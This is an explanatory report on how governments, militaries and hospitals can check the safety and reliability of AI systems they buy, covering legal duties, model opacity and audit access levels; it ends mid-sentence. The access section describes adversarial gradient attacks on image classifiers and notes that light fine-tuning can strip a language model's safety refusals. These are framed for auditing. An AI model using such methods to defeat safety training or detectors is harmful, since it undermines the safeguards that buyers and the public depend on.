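# Opacity and the limits of testing when buying AI systems

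## How buyers normally check what they buy, and why AI is different

Procurement is how an organisation acquires goods and services from outside. Governments, armed forces, hospitals and companies increasingly acquire AI systems this way. An AI system is the whole product that the buyer receives: one or more trained models, with the software, data and settings around them. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide that draws on interviews with 19 city employees, lists licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and chatbots among the systems in use in American cities. Armed forces buy AI that combines sensor data, recognises objects or steers vehicles, often as part of a larger weapon or platform.

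Many of these buyers have a duty to ensure that what they buy is safe and reliable. Most AI systems now on sale are built with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. These systems are often opaque, meaning that the people who must judge them cannot see, or cannot understand, how they work. They are also hard to test, for related reasons. Buyers' usual methods of checking were developed for ships, aircraft and ordinary software, and it is unclear how far those methods can satisfy the duty for machine-learning systems.

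### The six phases of a purchase

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report by Goussac and Boulanin (2026), divides a typical military purchase into six phases. Large civil purchases follow much the same course. The buyer first assesses its operational needs. This already requires evidence about performance, since the buyer has to know how well its present equipment does the job and in what conditions the new equipment will work. Next it turns the need into technical requirements. Goussac and Boulanin want these to be "explicit, testable and contractable". Testability matters because a requirement that nobody can test will produce no evidence later on.

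The buyer then explores the market and invites tenders. Most of the evidence comes from suppliers, as data sheets, test reports and references from earlier customers. (A supplier is the company that sells the system, which may not have built the model inside it.) During evaluation, negotiation and selection, the buyer compares these claims and can run its own trials of the competing products while it can still easily withdraw. The contract sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and an acceptance test on delivery determines whether the buyer takes over the product and pays. In the final review, failure records and users' complaints show whether the earlier evidence was reliable, but by then the buyer owns the product.

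This sequence suits a product whose design doesn't change. The US Air Force's F-35 fighter programme began in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. The sequence has suited software badly for decades. As Goussac and Boulanin point out, the engineer Barry Boehm proposed a "spiral" model of repeated building and testing in the 1980s because the step-by-step method had already failed for complex programs. With AI, the phases often overlap and repeat, and buyers are under pressure to shorten them. According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, the British Ministry of Defence has used a three-month fast track for software and AI since April 2026, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Some of that time was simply delay, but evidence accumulated during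 the rest.

### What counts as proof: a turbine disk

The terms used in checking products are easiest to learn from a conventional example, such as a turbine disk, the heavy metal wheel that carries the blades in a jet engine. If the disk bursts at speed, fragments can pass through the engine's casing and into the aircraft, so the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets strict rules for it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Rotor Overspeed Requirements* (2011) requires that, for most engine ratings, the disk not burst at 120 per cent of the maximum permissible speed in a test that normally lasts five minutes.

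**Verification** is checking that a system meets its written specification. NASA's handbook for systems engineers phrases this as "Was the end product realized right?" and lists analysis, demonstration, inspection and test as the four ways to answer the question. The obvious way to verify the disk is to spin it. The FAA says the test disk must have the worst combination of dimensions and material properties that the design allows, or be tested under conditions harsh enough to make up for the difference.

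**Validation** is checking that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. NASA phrases the question as "Was the right end product realized?" FAA guidance (2022) ties an engine disk's approved life to an "engine flight cycle", the flight profile the manufacturer used to calculate that life. An airline that flies a much harsher profile may own a disk that passed every verification test but is unsuitable for its routes.

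An **acceptance test** is the test that a delivered system must pass before the buyer takes it over and pays. At NASA, engineers verify a design once, then run a smaller set of checks on each unit to show that its workmanship matches that design. But every copy of a software program is the same, so there is little workmanship to check, and an acceptance test of software is useful only for what it reveals about the design.

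**Reliability** is the probability that a system performs its function without failure, over a stated period or number of uses, in stated conditions. If *N* is the number of flight cycles at which a disk fails, its reliability over *n* cycles is

R(n) = P(N > n).

Every term in this formula has an agreed meaning. Under the FAA's guidance, a part has failed when it has separated into two or more pieces or is no longer whole. A city that buys a chatbot has no such definition, so it must decide whether a misleading but literally true answer is a failure, and whether to count failures by answer or by conversation.

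**Safety** is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and a part's safety can differ from its reliability. Under the federal rule that CustomsMobile's *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests* reproduces, a manufacturer must show by test that an engine can lose its most critical blade without catching fire or tearing loose from its mountings. A blade can therefore fail without causing harm. There is no such assurance when a disk bursts, so a failure rate that would be tolerable for blades could be unacceptable for disks. The FAA calls a sufficiently unlikely combination of failures leading to overspeed "extremely remote", meaning a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per engine flight hour. Safety also depends on a part's surroundings. According to slides from NASA (2024), a machine-learning component may likewise be safe in one system and unsafe in another.

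**Assurance** is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. (Suppliers' "assurances" are promises.) The FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2007) shows how much work assurance can take. For an engine disk, the manufacturer needs an engineering plan that sets the number of flights after which the disk must be retired, a manufacturing plan that keeps each disk true to the design, and a service plan that governs maintenance and repair. Analysis, tests or service experience must show that loads, materials and operating conditions are "sufficiently well known and predictable".

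That last phrase explains why a few tests can support so much confidence. Engineers can use physics to extend the results to cases they haven't tested. The stress in a spinning disk rises with the square of its speed, so a disk at 120 per cent of maximum speed bears 1.2², or 1.44, times the stress it would bear at maximum speed. If it holds, it can also bear the load at any lower speed at the same temperature, so nobody has to test every speed. The FAA even accepts a calculation in place of a test if the new disk's shape, stresses and temperatures fall within the range of disks that engineers have already spun.

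### How a learned system gets its behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A benefits office might run a program that refuses any claim from a household above a certain income. An inspector can find that line of code and check it against the law. Such programs have bugs, sometimes serious, but as Eslami and colleagues observe, their developers often understood fairly precisely how inputs led to outputs.

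Machine learning works the other way round. Suppose a buyer wants a system that finds trucks in aerial photographs. The developers collect photographs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and attach to each the correct answer *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, "truck" or "no truck". They choose a very flexible formula *f* with a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as θ. At first the parameters are more or less random and so are the answers. A training program then measures the average error over all the examples,

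L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty for each wrong or hesitant answer. It changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times. Nobody ever writes down that a truck has wheels or casts a shadow. Whatever rule the system has ended up with lies in the parameter values, of which a large model has billions. Language models come out of a similar process: first they learn to predict the next piece of text, and then further training favours the kinds of answers their developers want.

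The method is useful where a full specification is missing. If someone could state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a truck, a programmer could code that rule and skip the training. A buyer can still require a score, for example that the system must find 95 per cent of the trucks in a given set of photographs, and can verify that it does. But the score describes the system's behaviour only on that set. Even a small grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of these are speckle, but the ones that matter (trucks in fog, under nets, half behind a barn) still far outnumber any collection that anyone could assemble. Two sets of parameters can fit the training examples equally well and still produce different results on a photograph that was not among them.

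The learned system also has no counterpart to the disk's square-of-the-speed rule. Success on a hard photograph does not guarantee success on one that looks easier to a person, because nobody knows in advance what makes a photograph hard for the model. This is the main technical difference between the disk and the learned system, and it weakens the familiar methods of assurance. An FAA research plan concludes that current software practice, which traces detailed requirements through the program and relies on repeatable tests, is "not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies". Contracts have a similar gap. CSIS notes that the British defence ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property were built around patents, designs and technical documents, not training data or model parameters. Training data and parameters are the nearest thing a learned system has to a design.

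### The argument from opacity

Under the heading "Opacity versus assurance", Goussac and Boulanin write that machine learning weakens the assumptions behind acceptance tests, which are that people can understand how a system behaves, define standards for it and find its failures by systematic evaluation. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, are hard to apply to learned systems, so evaluators fall back on simulations and operational trials. These give only a "partial picture" of how a system performs and might fail. When nobody can explain how an input led to an output, engineers also struggle to find the source of a failure. Elsewhere in the report, Goussac and Boulanin warn that states "cannot simply accept supplier assurances", and that judging suppliers' claims takes technical skill and a good deal of money.

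Put together, these remarks suggest an argument:

1. Before using a system, the buyer has a duty to hold grounds for confidence that it is safe and reliable.
2. Such grounds come from inspecting the system, from testing it or from the supplier's word.
3. Opacity blocks inspection.
4. Tests give only partial grounds.
5. The supplier's word is not enough.
6. Buyers lack the means to close the gap themselves.

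Therefore buyers cannot meet the duty as it stands.

The numbered form is a reconstruction, since Goussac and Boulanin do not set out premises. Their conclusion is also milder. They say that opacity makes engineers' work difficult, not that it makes inspection impossible. They also recommend that states build up testing expertise or use trusted outside evaluators, which would be pointless if buyers could never close the gap. The stronger version is still worth examining because each premise has some support and the conclusion, if true, would be serious for hospitals and city governments as well as armies.

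The argument is incomplete. A buyer with partial grounds for confidence breaches a duty only if the duty requires more, and no buyer has ever had complete proof that an aircraft was safe. The conclusion therefore depends on how much confidence the duty requires, which may be far more for a weapon than for a tool that summarises meetings. The argument also covers inspection, testing and the supplier's word only separately, but three weak sources may support one another. For example, a supplier's test report is stronger evidence once the buyer has repeated some of the tests on cases the supplier never saw. A defender of the argument has to show that the sources are still too weak when combined. The claim about buyers' resources may hold for a small town but not for a defence ministry with its own laboratories.

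Goussac and Boulanin describe a dilemma for procurement agencies. An agency can wait to buy a system until someone has firmly established that it meets existing safety and security standards, or it can revisit its standards of assurance and look for new performance measures that suit military AI. Waiting could mean missing the period when the system is most useful. In Ukraine, they say, an advantage from AI can vanish within months as the enemy adapts. The danger in revising the standards is that an agency in a hurry will choose measures that the product on offer already passes. Sometimes a standard deserves revision because it tests for the wrong things in a new technology. But an outsider may find it hard to tell such a revision from one that merely makes the standard easier to meet, unless the agency states what level of risk it accepted before and what level it accepts now.

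### How predictable are ordinary products?

The SIPRI passage somewhat overstates the contrast between conventional hardware and AI. According to the passage, aircraft, missiles and vehicles "exhibit deterministic behaviour", meaning that the same inputs and conditions give predictable outputs. Taken literally, this fits many learned systems better than it fits metal parts. A truck detector with fixed parameters and settings will normally give the same answer every time it receives the same photograph (though language models often add deliberate randomness), whereas two disks made from the same drawing will crack after different numbers of flights.

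Engine parts sometimes crack much too early. In 2020 a turbine disk made by Pratt & Whitney broke apart and sent debris through the engine's cowling. American Machinist reported that the company traced the failure to an "undetected subsurface material defect". The later failure of a compressor part led to the discovery that more parts were at risk. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2024) ordered ultrasonic inspections and early replacement of parts from certain production runs of powdered metal, because these could fail "significantly earlier than previously determined". The engines had passed certification under the rules described above.

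Conventional flight software has surprised its makers too. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. Investigators found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had produced false spikes, and that the flight computers' algorithm pushed the nose down when two spikes came about 1.2 seconds apart, a very rare pattern. *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, compares the accident with one on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue A320 bound for Newark dropped suddenly and at least 15 passengers reportedly needed hospital treatment. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and called for immediate changes to a large part of the fleet, about 6,000 aircraft by SIDC's count. SIDC thinks a stray cosmic ray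 is the more likely cause, because no solar particle storm was under way that day.

So the difference between AI and other complex products is partly one of degree. In the aviation cases, engineers could do a lot once something had gone wrong. Pratt & Whitney could identify the production runs involved, between November 2015 and September 2021, and list the parts outside them by serial number. Airbus rewrote the algorithm behind the Qantas accident. In 2025 it tested possible causes on a simulator linked to real aircraft components until only one remained, and within days most of the affected A320s had updated software or an older version known to be safe. With a learned model, an engineer may reproduce an error exactly but still have no faulty line of code to correct and no list of the other inputs that will cause the same mistake. Developers can retrain the model on more examples of the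 kind it got wrong, which may fix the error but may also change answers it used to get right.

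## What safety and reliability duties require of a buyer

The argument from opacity assumes that a buyer must have grounds to be confident that a system is safe and reliable before using it. No single rule states the duty in those terms. A defence ministry, a federal agency and a hospital follow different rules, some set by law and some by policy that the buyer's own superiors can change. These rules differ on what evidence the buyer needs, when it needs it and how confident it must be.

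### Whether a new weapon is lawful

International law contains few rules on military purchasing. Apart from bans on particular weapons, such as anti-personnel mines, the main one is the duty of legal review, as Goussac and Boulanin explain. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Only states that have joined the protocol have this duty. The United States has not, but its defence department's own rules require legal reviews.

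An Article 36 review concerns whether a weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon can be unreliable. But reliability can affect lawfulness, because the law of war forbids attacks that don't distinguish military targets from civilians. Suppose a missile chooses its own targets and mistakes one civilian bus in twenty for a troop carrier. Lawyers can't decide whether an army could lawfully fire it near a town unless they know that error rate and the conditions in which it holds. So Article 36 indirectly requires evidence of performance, early enough to affect the purchase. It doesn't specify how much evidence is needed, or whether the supplier's own figures are enough. But it does make the state responsible for determining whether the weapon is lawful, which suggests that the state can't simply adopt a supplier's conclusion.

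The protocol defines neither "new" nor "weapon, means or method of warfare". That mattered less when a weapon kept its design for years. Suppose a navy has reviewed a drone that recognises warships, and the supplier then retrains the model every month on more photographs of fishing boats. Each version has different parameters and may make different mistakes. The lawyers must start again each month if every version counts as new, but if none does, the navy may use a model that behaves quite differently from the one they reviewed. Goussac and Boulanin raise this question but do not settle it. A workable answer would be to repeat the review whenever a change could alter a fact on which the earlier review relied, such as how often the drone mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. The navy would still have to test each version to find out whether that rate had changed.

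It can also be hard to tell whether an AI system is a weapon. Targeting software inside a missile is clearly part of one and a program that schedules soldiers' dental appointments is not, but tools that combine sensor data and propose targets to a human officer are harder to classify. These tools don't fire anything, but their mistakes may determine who is killed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of a weapon system should be updated to count software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If a state decides that a tool falls outside Article 36, it has no duty to conduct a legal review, although the law of war still binds commanders who act on the tool's proposals.

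### American and British military rules

The most detailed military rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through verification, validation and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, whichever purchasing route the department uses. The directive defines failure broadly to include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, so a weapon has failed if it stops working because the enemy repaints its trucks.

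Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before operational use. For the first approval, adequate plans for testing are enough. For the second, the officials must verify that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, that someone will monitor it for changes in its data and surroundings, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. A modified weapon needs their approval again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. This is a clearer criterion for novelty than anything in Article 36, but it is still ambiguous for a learned system, because retraining can change the parameters without changing the program's code.

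The directive has wide exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior approvals, and neither do supervised systems that target objects, not people, to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals in urgent cases, but the waiver provision doesn't cover the separate section on testing. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the review to specific weapons, so outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the review is.

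On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up adoption, but it keeps a requirement for testing and makes it stricter in one respect. National security agencies must ensure that their AI is designed to be "robust", which the memorandum defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Buyers normally test a system in the conditions where they intend to use it. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods within 120 days,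 though officials may keep some of them secret.

Congress can impose requirements that the department cannot change on its own. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, along with guidelines for buying future ones. In June, a Senate committee approved a bill for the following fiscal year that would add a legal framework for autonomous weapons, with an emphasis on human judgement and responsibility (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

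The British Ministry of Defence's main directive on "dependable" AI is JSP 936, from November 2024. It covers every defence project that includes AI, including many systems that the American directive on weapons leaves out. In response, each of the ministry's commands and component organisations nominated a senior officer to make sure it had the right processes for responsible AI. JSP 936 sets "appropriate human oversight" as the standard for control, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The ministry's procurement model, also from 2024, is in tension with this directive. It favours giving forces a minimum usable version quickly and improving it later, over waiting for a "100% solution" that may come too late. Goussac and Boulanin note that the model doesn't explain how the ministry will honour its commitments on responsible AI during a purchase.

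International principles cover the most states but have the least legal force, since a state can ignore them without breaking a treaty. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine national and international sets of principles from 2019 to 2025, and eight of them include reliability, safety and security. They generally call for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and a way to disengage the system when necessary. These principles can still bind a purchasing officer, because ministries copy them into their own rules. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's 2020 ethical principles, which say that each AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses.

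### Federal agencies and European deployers

Most American federal agencies follow two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. The strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A system that recommends whether to refuse someone a disability benefit would normally qualify, but one that summarises meetings normally wouldn't. An agency must test high-impact AI and assess its likely impact before using it, and monitor it afterwards. If the agency can't comply with these minimum practices, it must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

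The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) requires agencies to do some of this work before they sign a contract. They must judge early, so far as practicable, whether a planned system is likely to have high-impact uses, and must test the products on offer while they compare bids. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every quarter, on data that the supplier can't see. The agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but must then watch closely and obtain results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

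These purchasing rules apply to contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025. They exclude intelligence agencies, components of national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors. Neither memorandum binds cities, states or private companies. Their duties come mainly from contracts, negligence law and any local rules.

The European Union's AI Act binds far more buyers, because it applies to both companies and public bodies, but it requires less of them. A hospital or city that uses an AI system is a "deployer", and the company that develops the system and puts it on the market is the "provider". For high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, the provider must show before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. The deployer's duties, set out in Article 26, mostly concern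 use. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

Article 26 imposes no general duty on deployers to test a system before first using it. For many high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own conformity without an outside body. A deployer can therefore comply with the Act while relying largely on the provider's claims. These rules do not cover armed forces, since the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

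The deployers' duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation, which it published on 24 July and which took effect three days later (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duties of both deployers and providers (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to systems that are built into products or serve as their safety components from 2 August 2028 (VdA).

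### Achieving a result or taking reasonable care

A duty may require a result or reasonable care. A courier who guarantees delivery by noon breaks the guarantee by arriving late, however bad the traffic was. A surgeon has a duty to operate competently, so a patient's death doesn't by itself show a breach.

Suppose a federal agency buys a system that recommends which disability claims to refuse. The agency sets a limit of 2 per cent for wrongly recommended refusals, then tests the system on 2,000 past claims that the supplier has never seen. It has experienced staff decide the correct outcome of each. The system wrongly recommends refusal in 24 claims, or 1.2 per cent, so the agency starts using it. Five weeks later, monitoring shows that one regional office, where many applicants fill in the form by hand, has wrongly refused 54 of 600 claims, or 9 per cent. The agency stops using the system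 there and reopens the cases.

If the agency's duty was to use a reliable system, it was in breach from the first day, weeks before it could have known. Its careful testing might reduce the penalty but wouldn't remove the breach. Another agency that tested nothing and happened to buy a good system would have complied. If the duty was to take reasonable care, the first agency probably complied and the second is in breach, even though none of its claimants suffered. An inspector would still ask whether the first agency should have expected handwritten forms and put more of them in the test, and whether five weeks was too long to miss the problem. The agency can prepare for these questions about its conduct by keeping a record of what it did and why.

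If the duty is to achieve a result, a buyer of an opaque system may well comply but can't be sure of that beforehand. Under a duty of care, the buyer can comply through steps it controls, but it has to work out which steps are reasonable for a system it can't see into.

The wording of the military and civil texts mostly supports the reading that requires care:

| Text | Legal force | How sure the buyer must be |
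|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Treaty law for states that have joined | The state must "determine" whether use would be lawful; no standard of proof |
| Directive 3000.09 | US defence department policy | "Sufficient confidence", with risk at "acceptable levels" |
| JSP 936 | British defence ministry policy | "Ambitious, safe and responsible" practices |
| M-25-22 | US federal policy | Tests of bids "to the greatest extent practicable" |
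| EU AI Act, Article 26 | EU law, from December 2027 | "Appropriate" measures to follow the provider's instructions |
| International principles | Political commitment | "Rigorous" testing |

Some of these texts strictly require particular steps. A state party that adopts a new weapon without a legal review breaches Article 36, even if its lawyers would have approved the weapon. An agency that skips the test of a high-impact system violates M-25-21 unless it has a waiver. But a buyer can take these steps and still end up with a bad system. NSPM-11 comes closest to requiring a result. It requires agencies to assure that their AI is designed to be reliable, and defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Hardly any complex system would meet that definition if it were taken literally. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone could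 enforce against the government in court, so a judge is unlikely to have to decide how literally to read the definition.

The first premise of the argument therefore fits American forces and federal agencies fairly well. It fits Article 36 only indirectly, since lawyers need evidence of performance to judge lawfulness. It fits European deployers poorly, because the Act places most of the burden of proof on the provider.

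### Acceptable failure without a number

None of the texts in the table states a maximum failure rate, though the FAA's rules for turbine disks set one in effect, because "extremely remote" stands for a range of probabilities. Directive 3000.09 makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which suggests that figures were meant to exist somewhere. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that isn't AI. For the AI, the official has the much vaguer task of helping to write testable requirements that put the ethical principles into effect.

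There is good reason to leave numbers out of general rules. M-25-22 covers both software that sorts letters and software that helps decide who receives a benefit, and an error rate that is acceptable for sorting letters could be unacceptable for deciding benefits. Directive 3000.09 ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of attacking the wrong target. It also makes clear that minimising failure doesn't mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level, which an army could do by not attacking at all.

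Most of these rules leave the buyer to choose a number. The missing numbers weaken the argument from opacity, because a critic can't show that a buyer's evidence falls short of a standard nobody has set, though the buyer can't show that its evidence is enough either. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols.

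In the benefits example, the agency set a poor limit. It capped wrongful refusals at 2 per cent overall, but what mattered to claimants was the rate at their own office. If it had required "no more than 2 per cent at any regional office, with 95 per cent confidence", it would have seen that its test was too small. The test's 2,000 claims were spread across 50 offices, which left 40 per office, too few to show that any office met the limit.

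### Whether reasonable effort is enough

If the duties require only reasonable effort, a buyer can comply by making that effort, even if the model is opaque to it. M-25-21 gives this view some support. It requires an agency without access to a system's code, model or data to test in other ways, for example by submitting queries and observing the outputs. OMB evidently expected agencies to buy systems they couldn't inspect and still comply.

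The objection defeats the conclusion that buyers cannot meet the duty at all. Compliance still isn't easy, because a reasonable effort has to meet some standard. Goussac and Boulanin hold that states must be able to test suppliers' claims independently. They derive this mainly from the principles on explainability, reliability and bias, which are a weaker legal basis than "must" suggests. Yet the binding texts also support independent testing for most public buyers. Article 36 leaves the determination to the state, and M-25-22 requires agencies to test competing products. An official who had only read the supplier's test report would find it hard to call that a reasonable effort under either. A European deployer could defend it more easily, since Article 26 allows it to rely on the provider's assessment.

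A buyer with little money and few experts might cite the word "practicable" to argue that it couldn't test independently. This argument is more convincing from an army under attack than from an agency whose current system works tolerably well, because the agency can decline to buy. American rules also provide for refusal. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 can end with an order not to field the weapon, and M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. How much testing a buyer can reasonably skip depends partly on what it would lose by waiting.

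## Opacity: what cannot be understood and what is not shown

A buyer that could look inside an AI system and see that it worked properly would depend much less on tests. The third premise of the argument from opacity is that buyers can't do this. Several things can stop them, and some are easier to remove than others. Goussac and Boulanin list opacity, commercial sensitivities and technical literacy as separate challenges for military buyers. The sociologist Jenna Burrell had treated all three as kinds of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes Burrell's scheme as covering cases where a developer conceals parts of a system, where a user lacks the knowledge to interpret them, and where the system's reasoning can't be put into terms that any human can follow. Burrell separated the three because they call for different remedies, according to *From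 Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

### One risk score, three obstacles

Wisconsin's Department of Corrections uses COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In 2013 a judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the supplier, then called Northpointe, kept its scoring method secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores, but only with written warnings. These had to state, among other things, that the company had not disclosed how it weighed the factors and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

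The method itself was apparently simple. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a sum of five terms:

score = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(education and work problems) + w₅(history of non-compliance).

The guide leaves out the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₅. This opacity comes from secrecy, so disclosure would remove it. The state could have made disclosing the weights a condition of the contract, and a statistician could then have worked out by hand how much an extra year of age lowered a score.

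An official without statistical training might still misread the result. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical recidivism tool with the same error rate for black and white people, but whose errors all overstate the risk for black people and understate it for white people. An official who sees only the equal error rates may conclude that the tool is fair. A colleague who knew which further figures to ask for would help this official, but more disclosure wouldn't help much.

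Suppose the supplier replaces the formula with a neural network of a billion parameters, trained on whole case files, and discloses everything to Wisconsin. The state's experts can read every parameter and still be unable to explain why one man scored 8 and another 3. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) gives the usual remedy, which is to choose a model that people can interpret, even if it is perhaps less accurate. For predicting reoffending, there may be no loss of accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67 per cent of the time on records from a Florida county, against about 65 per cent for COMPAS. Zick and colleagues believe that simple models can match complex ones in many health and criminal justice applications. That is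 much less likely for photographs or free text, where nobody has found a short formula that works nearly as well as a large network.

Suppliers can also pass off secrecy as complexity. A Harvard laboratory looked for ways that a supplier could comply with the wording of a procurement checklist while defeating its purpose. One was to claim that its algorithm was too complex to explain. Zick and colleagues warn that an official who knows little about AI may accept this claim. A buyer can test it by asking how many inputs and parameters the algorithm has, and how accurate the best simple model the supplier tried was.

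In defence, some of the secrecy comes from the buyer. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, expects military AI to remain highly classified, partly because details of how a system works could help an enemy interfere with it or poison its data. An army may therefore have full rights to inspect a system but be unable to show it to the university researchers who could make sense of it.

### What a buyer can check at each level of access

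How much a buyer can inspect depends on what the supplier hands over. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main levels of access for outside auditors, which apply equally well to buyers:

| Access | What the buyer receives | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to its own queries | Scores on test cases, and failures that testers can provoke by trial and error |
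| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | All the parameters and internal activations, with the ability to retrain the model | Worst-case inputs, internal features and hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the supplier's own test results | Gaps in the data, shortcuts in development and tests the supplier did not run |

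Activations are the numbers that a model computes on the way from a particular input to its answer. With these and the parameters, a buyer can search for failures much more efficiently. Suppose it wants to know whether tiny changes to a photograph can make a truck detector miss a truck. The useful quantity is the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's error rises as that pixel gets brighter. A buyer with white-box access can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. It then nudges every pixel in the harmful direction:

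x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ),

where *x* is the photograph, ℓ the error and ε the size of the nudge. A buyer that sees only probabilities has to estimate the gradient from outside. The plainest way is to brighten one pixel at a time, which takes 10,001 queries for a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels. Cleverer methods need fewer, but Casper and colleagues describe many such attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

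Retraining reveals other risks. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and further training on a few harmful examples can make it accessible again. A buyer that plans to adapt a model to its own documents would want to know how easily doing so could undo the supplier's safety training, but it can't find out from queries alone.

White-box access doesn't include the training data. A company that downloads a model with public parameters may be able to inspect every parameter without learning what examples the model was trained on. Records of the training can reveal problems that would take a very long time to find in the parameters, for instance that the people who labelled the examples all came from one country. Source code is less informative for an AI system than for ordinary software. Casper and colleagues criticise Google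 for telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Google had a point about code, but the limits of code are a reason to give auditors the parameters and data as well.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence about the system being examined. The same method works on any kind of model, and the supplier has less to fear from leaks. Buyers ultimately care about what the system does, and documents can describe a different model from the one on sale. These are good reasons to insist on queries, but they don't show that queries are enough. Queries can expose a failure, but Casper and colleagues point out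 that no finite number of them can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

Suppliers who worry about losing trade secrets can give auditors deeper access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or giving them full access in a secure room on the developer's premises. Remote access is still hard to design, because some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. The secure room has precedents, such as the on-site inspection of nuclear facilities. A defence ministry could probably demand it more easily than a small hospital.

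### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification goes further than any search for failures. It is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a truck detector *f* and a photograph *x* that it labels correctly, a typical property is

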